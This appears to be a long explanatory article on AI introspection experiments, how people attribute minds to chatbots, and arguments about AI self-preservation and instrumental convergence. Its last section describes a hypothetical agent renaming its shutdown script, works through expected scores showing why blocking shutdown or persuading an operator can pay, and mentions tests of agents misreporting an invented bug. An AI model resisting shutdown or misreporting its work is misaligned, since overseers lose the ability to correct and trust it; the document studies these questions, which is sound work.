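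But training a model in what to say about itself can change how it calculates its answers, even when nobody asks it to say those things. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty when a user interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an AI agent had invented a software bug and now had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose back to 0.22.

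### Can a model detect its own internal state?

A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. If it writes that it is a transformer-based language model, it may be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets stricter conditions for introspection. A self-report has to be accurate, it has to change when the internal state changes, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. The model should also recognize the state internally before putting it into words, a condition Lindsey could test only indirectly.

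To meet the first two conditions, Lindsey created the internal state himself. He recorded the model's internal numbers when he asked it to talk about a word, subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference as a vector for the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its internal numbers, injected a vector in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

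Under the best settings found, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected that a concept had been injected and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to notice one, though a low rate of false alarms is still possible. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

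Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. They didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". Explaining the experiment to the model made a large difference, however. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Ordinary conversations are more like this version, because users don't tell a chatbot which internal event to look for.

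In another test, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the word was intentional. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model often accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model was apparently checking an earlier internal state, which is a real form of self-monitoring, although it made up the reason.

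Researchers have since repeated the injection experiment elsewhere. Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as the assistant character, so they think the ability comes largely from post-training. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) found that large open-source models could often detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify the injected concept. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

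This suggests that detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities, at least in those models. A model that reports "something unusual about apples" may have correctly detected a change but misidentified it.

Gurnee and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Sonnet 4.5. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at passing J-space content from one position to another, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The drop shows that these reports depended on information inside the model. The 54% isn't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the injections were different.

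In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before post-training. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was monitoring its own thinking, but they have not shown that its failure to avoid the concept caused "damn" to appear. The instruction alone might have caused it, so the result does not establish that the model was annoyed at its own failure.

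Claude 3.5 Haiku also had a simpler form of self-monitoring. Its "can't answer" features were active by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppressed them. This helps explain some hallucinations. If the model has learned to recognise a researcher's name but not the titles of their papers, the familiar name can switch off the "can't answer" features, and the model invents a title. The model's confidence then reflects how familiar the name is, but the user takes it as a sign that the title is real.

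### "I don't want to be switched off"

When a chatbot writes that it doesn't want to be shut down, something in its context and weights made those words likely. The user may have asked a leading question, or the conversation may have turned into a story about a machine. Post-training may have produced a character that talks this way. The sentence might also report an internal state that represents shutdown as something to avoid. Each of these would produce the same words, so we can't tell from the words alone which explanation is correct.

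In one example, Lindsey injected the concept "shutdown" into Opus 4.1. The model detected an injected thought and identified it correctly, and its reply also included a claim of an emotional reaction. Lindsey can confirm that the model registered something about shutdown because he injected the concept himself. He points out that he did not design the experiment to check the claim about emotion.

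To test where language about experience comes from, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness. Removing the strongest J-space content made the replies much more mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. So these descriptions depend on a particular part of the model's internal state and are not random phrases.

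But the same thing happened when the models described another person, such as someone opening a letter from a friend they had not heard from in years. The descriptions stayed detailed but became more like a log of events. The removal had affected how the models wrote about anyone's experience, including that of fictional people, so the result can't show that the models were reporting their own experiences when they wrote about themselves.

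A denial is no better as evidence. A chatbot that writes "I'm only a program and have no wishes" is also producing text that training made likely, and the statement could be correct even if it isn't based on any examination of the chatbot's internal state. Training can even hide an ability. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended not to take part in his experiments, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

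A calculation with invented numbers shows how little either statement should change someone's mind. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has an internal state of the kind the sentence describes. Suppose also that a chatbot with such a state would say it doesn't want to be switched off in 30% of conversations on the subject, and that one without it would say so in 25%, because both learned from the same stories and conversations. After hearing the statement, the chance is:

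(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 0.12

If the chance that a chatbot wishes to go on living starts at 10%, and the chatbot denies the wish in every conversation where it doesn't claim to have it, a denial lowers that chance to about 9%. The result depends on how much more often a chatbot with the wish would claim to have it than a chatbot without it, and nobody knows that figure. The claim would be strong evidence if chatbots without the wish almost never made it, but that is hard to believe because their training text is full of characters who want to go on living.

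To test whether the statement reports something inside the model, researchers would have to change the suspected internal state, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the statement changed. They would also have to check that they had not just made the model more likely to write about shutdown, or about feelings in general. If the statement passed these tests, it would be a report of something inside the model. Researchers would need a separate test, observing the model's actions as well as its words, to find out whether that state also affected what the model did when someone tried to replace it.

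## Why people supply a familiar mechanism or a mind

Very few people who read "I don't want to be switched off" from a chatbot can run such tests, so they interpret the sentence using whatever idea of a chatbot they already have. In the surveys and interviews, people often thought of a chatbot as a familiar machine, such as a database, and sometimes as something like a person. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several reasons why people form these ideas, and the reasons bear on whether a better explanation would change anyone's mind.

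### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), their participants felt they knew how bicycles and zips work until they had to explain them in detail, and then their confidence collapsed.

The daily users in the Rutgers survey seem to fit this pattern, since they were more confident than other people but hardly more accurate. But respondents did not have to explain how a chatbot works and then rate their understanding again, so the results could also reflect ordinary overconfidence.

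In the closest test on AI that *Irresponsible Counselors* describes, Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of an AI system's behaviour. The users felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Receiving an explanation seems to have helped produce a false sense of understanding, whereas having people explain bicycles themselves removed it.

People can also keep a simplified understanding despite contrary evidence. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect such an understanding from facts that don't fit it. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot is a database could blame an invented book title on a faulty entry.

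The illusion explains why people feel sure of a wrong account, but not why they choose that account over other wrong ones or why daily use doesn't correct it.

### Why a wrong picture can seem to work

A person's picture of a machine can be useful even if it doesn't match what happens inside. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that people can predict the behaviour of even a very complicated algorithm if it meets three conditions. It must be available, meaning that it uses something people would think of; compact, meaning that they can hold its behaviour in mind as a single idea; and aligned, meaning that it applies that idea as they would.

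They tested this on 1,250 Americans with 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it did not.

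The complexity of the calculation mattered much less. One of the predictable algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate how factual a post sounded, while an unpredictable one just counted first-person pronouns, which few people thought of.

Popowski and colleagues studied feeds rather than chatbots, but their three conditions help explain why chatbots are easy to predict in some situations and baffling in others. A question about the capital of Germany meets all three. The user thinks of the right idea at once (the model will name the capital), it is a single idea, and the model almost always does what the user would do.

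Availability fails when the answer depends on text the user can't see, such as a stored note about Thai food. Compactness fails when an answer reflects several things, such as the training text, the assistant character, the company's instructions and a filter, because no single familiar idea covers them all.

Alignment fails when a model makes mistakes that a person wouldn't, or when sampling produces an unlikely token. The experiment included something similar to sampling, which was random noise added to the number of likes. Participants could predict a ranking by likes about 80% of the time or better without the noise, but only slightly above 60% of the time with it.

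Participants could also predict well while misunderstanding the rule. Many thought the ranking by likes also used reposts or views, which tend to rise with likes. Across the experiment, 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

The database theory of chatbots may survive in the same way. It correctly predicts the answer "Berlin" and works for most questions that the training text answers many times. It fails when the model invents the title of a research paper, but a user who doesn't look for the paper never finds out. Participants in the experiment learned from practice rounds when they were wrong, while CNTI's interviewees, who seldom opened the links under an answer, had no comparable feedback.

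### Fluent text as a sign of a speaker

People infer minds from very little evidence. In a classic experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers described pursuit, conflict and fear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that aren't human.

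One proposed explanation is evolutionary. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, but the opposite mistake can be fatal, so our ancestors may have done better by sometimes seeing agents that weren't there. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and it isn't specific to chatbots.

Language is a much more specific cue. Until recently, only people could give long and varied answers that suited the situation. Descartes treated this ability as the only reliable outward sign of thought and argued that no machine could have it.

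In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into replies. Yet he found that users readily credited it with understanding, which he called "powerful delusional thinking". Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think that knowing you are talking to a computer may not prevent it.

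Research on "computers as social actors" supports that view. It holds that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. Ammari and colleagues use this idea to explain why an apology from ChatGPT made students more likely to return to it. On this account, a student can accept the apology without believing that ChatGPT is sorry.

ELIZA showed that a program with almost no understanding can produce text that gives an impression of understanding. As Freire and colleagues also caution, this does not mean that every program that gives this impression lacks understanding.

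Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed the best-known general theory of anthropomorphism. In their theory, people are more likely to see something as human when it readily brings to mind what they know about people, when they need to understand and predict it, and when they want company. A chatbot can involve all three factors because it talks, sometimes behaves unpredictably, and is available when nobody else is.

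*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the first factor. In the study, 58 participants talked to versions of a chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 2.0, that were instructed to show more or less warmth and competence, and rated them on seven-point scales. Participants rated the warmest versions 1.3 points higher than the least warm on how human they seemed, while competence made no significant difference to this rating. Competence mattered most for trust, which rose by 2.3 points between the least and most competent versions, compared with 0.6 points between the least and most warm.

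Another 57 participants talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. It seemed more human when it wrote as if it shared the user's feelings and when it wrote as if it understood them, but only the appearance of understanding made people trust it more.

The researchers did not vary how lonely people were or how much they needed to predict the chatbot, so the experiment provides little evidence about the second and third factors. The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of about 21. But if the result holds more widely, a developer could quickly make a model seem more human by instructing it to be friendlier, whereas a large improvement in its mathematics might not have that effect.

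### Three ways to predict the same chatbot

Treating a chatbot as if it had a mind can also be a practical choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances people can take to predict what something will do, and they can apply each one to a chatbot that has just been asked, "What is the capital of Germany?"

We take the physical stance when we predict a model's answer from its mechanism. For Llama 3 70B, that means working through about 140 billion operations for each token. This would give the right probabilities, but nobody could do it by hand.

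We take the design stance when we predict what a thing will do from what it is for. The developers built the chatbot to answer questions, so it will probably answer this one, in the language of the question and in a sentence or two.

When we take the intentional stance, we treat a chatbot as if it had beliefs and aims. If someone asks it for the capital of Germany, we assume that it knows the answer and wants to help, so we predict that it will write "Berlin". This prediction takes a second and is nearly always right.

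In Popowski and colleagues' terms, the idea of a helpful, knowledgeable person is available and compact. It is often aligned too, because people with beliefs and aims wrote most of the training text, and post-training made the model likely to write as one helpful speaker. The intentional stance is therefore reasonable for everyday predictions. But correctly predicting that a model will answer "Berlin" doesn't show that it contains a wish to help, and the stance can mislead. For instance, someone who takes this stance would expect a chatbot asked how it added 36 and 59 to report the method it used, which Claude 3.5 Haiku did not do.

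How people interpret odd output depends heavily on the stance they fall back on. Ammari and colleagues cite research in which experienced users saw ChatGPT's nonsense as an error, but novices took it for an autonomous act and developed a general fear of AI. They attribute the novices' reaction to the lack of a mental model that could make sense of the output.

Dennett's scheme suggests why a novice might see a motive behind a strange sentence instead of an error. A person can call something an error only if they have some idea of what the system should have done and how it could go wrong. A novice without that idea can still ask what a speaker would mean by the sentence, and a strange motive may then seem to be the explanation.

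Even experienced people can get the answer wrong, because calling odd behavior "just a bug" can keep them from looking for its cause. When models trained on insecure code started to express hostility, the cause was systematic, and someone who dismissed the first hostile reply as a glitch would have missed it.

### How many people think a chatbot has a mind

When asked directly, most people think it unlikely that current AI systems feel anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how likely it was that any AI system then had subjective experience. The survey defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median answer was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were higher, at 12%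 and 16%, because some people in each group gave much higher figures.

Both groups expected this to change. For the year 2100, the median was 70% among researchers and 60% among the public.

The public and researchers disagreed more about what subjective experience is needed for. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No task on the list had a majority of researchers saying the same. Someone who shares the public's view and then meets a chatbot that seems to be a good therapist must either change that view, conclude that the chatbot has experiences, or decide that it isn't a good therapist. The surveys are from 2024, so we can't learn from them which of these people have chosen as chatbots have improved since.

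In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to rate, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The ratings fell into three groups. "Cognitive" capacities, such as remembering and knowing things, averaged 4.6. "Emotional" capacities, which also included having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will, averaged 1.75. "Physiological" capacities averaged 1.1.

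That was in November 2024. In August 2025, they put ten of the 40 items to a new sample. The average for the five cognitive items was 5.2, compared with 5.6 before, while the average for the five emotional items, including intentions, was about the same (2.2, compared with 2.1). The two samples were selected slightly differently, but these figures show no sign that people were coming to see more intention in language models.

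Other recent surveys found that a majority of participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious, according to Peters (2026) in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*. In one of them, by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), a third of the participants denied ChatGPT any experience, two thirds gave it at least a little, and the median rating was 16 on a scale from 0 to 100, as Caviola (2025) reports in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*. Its results amount to a majority only if every answer above zero counts as a yes. A journalist could truthfully report either that most people think ChatGPT may be conscious or that most people think it has very little consciousness, if any.

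A chatbot's own claims seem to affect people less than one might fear. Caviola describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people played a game with GPT-4 and could earn more money by "harming" it. The researchers had instructed the model to act as if it were sentient, so it described its suffering at length and begged the player to stop when harmed, and expressed gratitude or relief when spared.

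Players rated its capacity to suffer before and after the game, from 0 for none to 100 for a capacity like a human's. The average rose from 9.5 to 15.1. Players tended to regard the pleas as pretence, and they were right in that the researchers had asked for the performance. However, the game was short and artificial, so its results may not apply well to someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every evening for a year.

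In another set of studies, Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine Emma, an AI colleague in the year 2200 who seems exactly like a human on a video call. Participants also read that experts unanimously agreed that Emma had real feelings. Even so, 70% rated an ant as more sentient than Emma.

Other participants read that Emma was a digital copy of a biological human, with all the brain capacities that make people sentient. This raised her rating only slightly, to about the level of an ant. Many people seem to believe fairly firmly that a computer can't feel, and describing the mechanism does little to change their minds. But an imagined colleague may affect people less than a real one.

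### Do people mean what they answer?

Peters questions whether survey answers express beliefs. He lists ten attitudes that could explain the statement "the chatbot is conscious". A company may imply it for marketing, a respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of an online forum for a companion app may say it to show loyalty to the group. A user may play along, as people do with characters in a cartoon. Someone may treat a chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without believing that it is. The list ends with half-formed beliefs, full beliefs and delusions.

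Political surveys have the same problem. Some American conservatives told pollsters that Barack Obama was the antichrist, and researchers have interpreted this answer as a way for respondents to show support for their own side. Peters points out that these respondents did not behave like people who thought the antichrist was in office.

The argument also applies to denials. A person may sincerely say in a survey that chatbots feel nothing and still feel guilty after insulting one. This makes the survey figures less certain, but Peters offers no data on how common each attitude is, so his argument doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low.

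People's willingness to make sacrifices would be better evidence. Allen and Caviola's game was suited to measuring this because sparing the AI cost players money, but the figures of 9.5 and 15.1 come from ratings, not from players' choices. Even those choices would need careful interpretation, since some players may have paid just to avoid reading the pleas.

### What an explanation changes

People who lack a good picture of how a model works may not gain one from an explanation. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes much research on explainable AI as assuming that explanations let users form a mental model close to what the system can really do. Chromik's result is one reason to doubt that assumption.

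Chen and colleagues tested general explanations of language models with three videos, each under five minutes long, based on Dennett's stances. One presented models as machines and described the mechanism that generates text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for. The third presented them as companions with intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion, and short account of how models learn from data.

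In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the 470 participants at random to one of the videos or to no video. Everyone then rated the 40 capacities.

| Capacities rated from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said.

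The machine video did not lower the ratings. People already rated emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale, so those ratings had little room to fall. The cognitive ratings could have fallen, but it isn't clear that they should have, since they include "doing computations", which a language model certainly does.

People who had watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47), although the ratings themselves were not reliably higher. Their extra confidence may have been justified by what they learned, but we would also expect it from the illusion of explanatory depth after five minutes of clear narration.

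Viewers of the tool video trusted the output of language models more than viewers of the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). This complicates the common worry that describing a system in human terms makes people trust it more.

The second experiment measured the behaviour of 604 new participants. They watched either a video or no video, then answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. With each question, they saw a reply from an invented language model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half were self-contradictory. One contained the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that diving there is completely banned.

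Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this rate hardly varied with the video they had seen. They agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the inconsistent ones. The gap was wider among people who had seen the machine video (87% versus 57%).

Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so someone who ignored it completely would still agree with it about half the time. Viewers of the machine video agreed with 57% of the replies that contradicted themselves, which means they gave those replies very little weight. But they agreed with 87% of the consistent replies, and half of those were also wrong. The explanation made people more careful about a fault they could see in the text, but it gave them no way to spot a false reply that was consistent, and a short account of the mechanism could hardly have done so.

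Experience with Theta also lowered the cognitive ratings given by people who had watched the companion or tool video. Those who rated the model after answering the questions gave lower ratings than those who rated it before. Ordinary use may not have this effect, because Theta was wrong far more often than a real chatbot is likely to be. Chen and colleagues also measured only the immediate effect of a single video, whereas people outside the study hear many conflicting messages about AI.

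Knowledge can affect enthusiasm as well as caution. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it, because it is more likely to seem magical to them. This suggests that explaining the mechanism might make people less keen, but viewers of the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who had watched no video (4.98 against 4.48). The results are compatible, because people can think well of AI without wanting to use it, and a five-minute video doesn't give them years of knowledge. Together, they show that we can't assume explanation will make people either warmer or cooler towards AI.

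Showing people how a model behaves might work better than telling them. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman showed each of 19 people at a university a single answer from GPT-4 and, in separate rounds, two sets of ten answers to the same question. They hoped the ten answers would reveal the sampling behind each one, so that people would see the model as less human and more like a source to check.

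The study found no significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed. It had 19 participants, most from computer science and few inclined to see human qualities in things, so only a large effect would have shown up. The participants' comments on the answers are more useful.

Some people drew the intended lesson. One explained that a single answer was easy to trust, but conflicting answers showed that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Others interpreted the same evidence to fit what they already believed. One thought the variation made the model seem more human, because a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the wording. Another saw ten answers that agreed and concluded that the model might be drawing on "a reliable source or database".

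Agreement among the answers shows only that the weights and the context make an answer likely. One item in the study was a puzzle about three women. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa, who has a brother, is the youngest in hers. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce a set of ten replies, seven of which begin by naming Keira.

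## What "choosing to protect itself" can mean

An AI agent is sorting a company's invoices when it finds a script that will shut it down at noon. It renames the script, the shutdown fails, and the agent keeps sorting. Someone who says the agent "chose to protect itself" could mean that its action kept it running, that something inside it steers it towards staying on, or that it feels a wish to continue. People easily move from one claim to another, but each needs its own evidence.

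### Behaviour, goals and feelings

The claim about behaviour is the easiest to check. Self-preserving behaviour is any output or action, whatever its cause, that makes a model's shutdown or replacement less likely. A log shows whether the agent renamed the script, and a test run shows whether the script would otherwise have worked. If the agent had renamed a harmless copy, the claim would be false.

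*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* tests whether a small model prefers KEEP, which leaves a process running, or STOP, which accepts the shutdown. The paper calls a preference for KEEP "self-preservation-like" but does not infer a motive from it. The options were labelled A and B, and the test measured only the probability of each letter as the next token, so nothing was actually shut down. Each scenario appeared twice with the letters swapped, since models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for.

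A self-preservation goal is an internal state that steers a model towards keeping itself running across many different situations. Researchers would have evidence of such a goal if the model resisted shutdown during different tasks, tried another route when the first one failed, and accepted worse results on its task to stay on. The evidence would be stronger if they could stop all of this behaviour by weakening one internal state. Resistance that appears with only one task and one wording is evidence against such a goal.

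*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old program with a better one, then reject the same replacement when told that it is the old program. The facts about the two programs haven't changed, so the model's role must have made the difference. The reversal could come from a goal of self-preservation, but it could also come from a habit learned from stories in which machines defend themselves.

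There is no agreed test for whether a model feels a wish to continue. Evidence that it does would have to come from a theory of what produces feelings and signs that the model has the features the theory requires. If the model lacked those features, that would count against the wish, but only for people who accept the theory.

The model's own statements are little help because training can produce them. *When AI Says It Feels* describes how researchers rewarded five small models for humanlike answers to questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" and "Do you fear death?" They used only 90 questions and a few consumer graphics cards. Reversing the sign of the reward made the same models' answers less humanlike. The researchers make no claim about real consciousness. They also cite work by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on claims of consciousness. Those models then expressed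 sadness about shutdown, although the training text never mentioned it.

### Two inferences that fail

A system that only calculates can still protect itself, as chess programs do. A chess program works through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. Positions that lead to checkmate score badly, so the program moves its king out of danger.

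The same program does nothing when someone reaches for the plug, because the plug isn't on the board and no chess move can affect it. Whether a calculation protects the system that runs it depends on what information goes in and what the output can do. The invoice agent had the shutdown script in its context, and its software could rename files.

The agent's resistance also doesn't show that it wants to live, because several causes could lead to the same act. The agent may have had two conflicting instructions and followed the one about invoices. It may have continued the situation as a story about a machine in danger, as the role-play view suggests. The table lists some possible causes and, for each, a change that should stop the renaming if that cause is responsible.

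| Possible cause | Change that should stop the renaming |
|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | State clearly that shutdown takes priority over the invoices |
| Staying on helps to finish the task | Have another program finish the invoices |
| The context reads like a story | Remove the dramatic details |
| A goal of staying on for its own sake | None of these |

The resistance may also come from an unlikely random draw, and repeated runs would show how rare it is. Causes can combine, so a change may reduce the resistance without ending it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* notes that Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected to one well-known test because conflicting instructions might explain its result.

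### How staying on can help with almost any goal

A system can have a reason to stay on without caring about its survival. Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarized his argument by saying that a robot built to play good chess can't play once it is off.

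The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to other goals. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival is one of his examples, since an agent that still exists can usually do more to achieve its goal.

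Bostrom objected to Omohundro's term "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and his own argument did not rely on humanlike feelings. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

The argument is easy to follow with invented numbers. An agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if it is shut down first. There is a 30% chance of shutdown, and blocking the shutdown costs 1 point. Its expected scores are:

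complying: 0.7 × 10 = 7

blocking: 10 − 1 = 9

An agent that picks the higher score blocks the shutdown, although neither score includes points for survival. If its designers add a penalty of 5 for interfering, blocking the shutdown scores 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so complying scores higher.

Any penalty above 2 would be enough here, but the right size depends on the task. If the task were worth 100 points, complying would score 70, and blocking would score 94 even with the penalty of 5. The penalty also has to cover every way of interfering. If it applies to renaming a script but not to talking the operator out of running it, an agent that loses only 1 point by persuading the operator still scores 9. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro proposed the broader remedy of including other people's interests in what the agent tries to maximise.

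The agent has no reason to block if a copy of it would finish the task, since complying then scores 10. Bostrom noted that software can easily copy itself, so such an agent may have little reason to preserve any one copy. It would have more reason to resist a change to its goal, because a copy with a different goal would not finish the task.

### What the argument assumes

The agent in the example has information about the coming shutdown and a way to stop it. It calculates the expected result of each option and chooses the better one. Its score depends only on achieving a future goal, the deduction for blocking the shutdown, and any further penalty.

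Real agents may have several goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for many goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown, we therefore need to know how much weight it gives to the other things it values.

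The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources or improve itself first, because that would only delay the delivery.

### What the proofs show

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states, each with its own reward, and always follows the course that earns the most reward. They asked which courses would be best under most ways of assigning the rewards.

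In a simple case, the agent can end up switched off or in one of nine other states, which it can reach only by staying on. If the rewards for all ten are random and independent, being off has the highest reward one time in ten, and staying on is best the other nine times. Staying on is usually best because it gives the agent more options, so the agent doesn't need a survival instinct to choose it. Turner and colleagues offered the proof partly to answer critics who thought such worries came from seeing AI as human.

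They proved it only for agents that behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction holds for a trained system only insofar as the system optimises the reward that its developers used in training.

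Gallow also chose an agent's desires at random, but found no better than even odds that the agent would make choices that promote its survival. He did find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, and in particular decisions these may also promote survival. The two results are closer than they first appear, since Turner's agent tends to stay on because that leads to more states. If being on led to only one state, random rewards would favour it half the time.

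Both proofs treat goals as if they were drawn at random, but training doesn't produce goals that way. Krakovna and Kramár took training into account in a 2023 result, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, for every such function that favours shutdown, there are others that favour staying on, so the system is likely to resist shutdown.

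Thorstad objects that this assumption leaves no room for learning from similar cases. Under that assumption, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes would have an even chance of stealing an albino one if it had never seen one in training. Current models generalise much better than that, though not perfectly.

A different result, from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, shows when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The paper considers a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

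Suppose the robot's plan is equally likely to benefit the person by 10 points or harm them by 6. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person stops the plan only when it is harmful, the average is 5. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it information about the plan.

This reason to wait weakens when the robot is more certain or the person makes mistakes. If the robot is sure the plan is worth 10 and expects the person to stop it by mistake 30% of the time, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 10. The earlier example with the task worth 10 has the same problem, because the agent learns nothing from the shutdown about whether the task is worth finishing. Sometimes it is even right to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a driverless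 car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

Thorstad notes that his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent might likewise prefer to continue its task but prefer to stop once someone asks. It will prefer to stop only if it gives enough weight to the request, and we can't learn from a proof whether training has produced such an agent.

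### Why a language model may not fit

A language model isn't built to add up points as the agent in the example does. It may produce a request to rename a script because the context and its weights make that request likely, without anything inside it comparing 7 with 9. Or it may have learned to make such comparisons.

Training on human text also gives a model information about much more than its assigned task. Using a scenario from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is some evidence that a model won't pursue a badly worded goal literally. But it was a chat about an imaginary situation, and a model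 may behave differently when it has tools and a long task to finish.

Training on human preferences can add something like the penalty in the worked example, if raters favour replies that accept human control. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks may have the opposite effect. A model that has had a lot of this reinforcement learning, and runs in an agent loop with an instruction to finish no matter what, is much closer to the agent in the argument than a chatbot answering an everyday question is.

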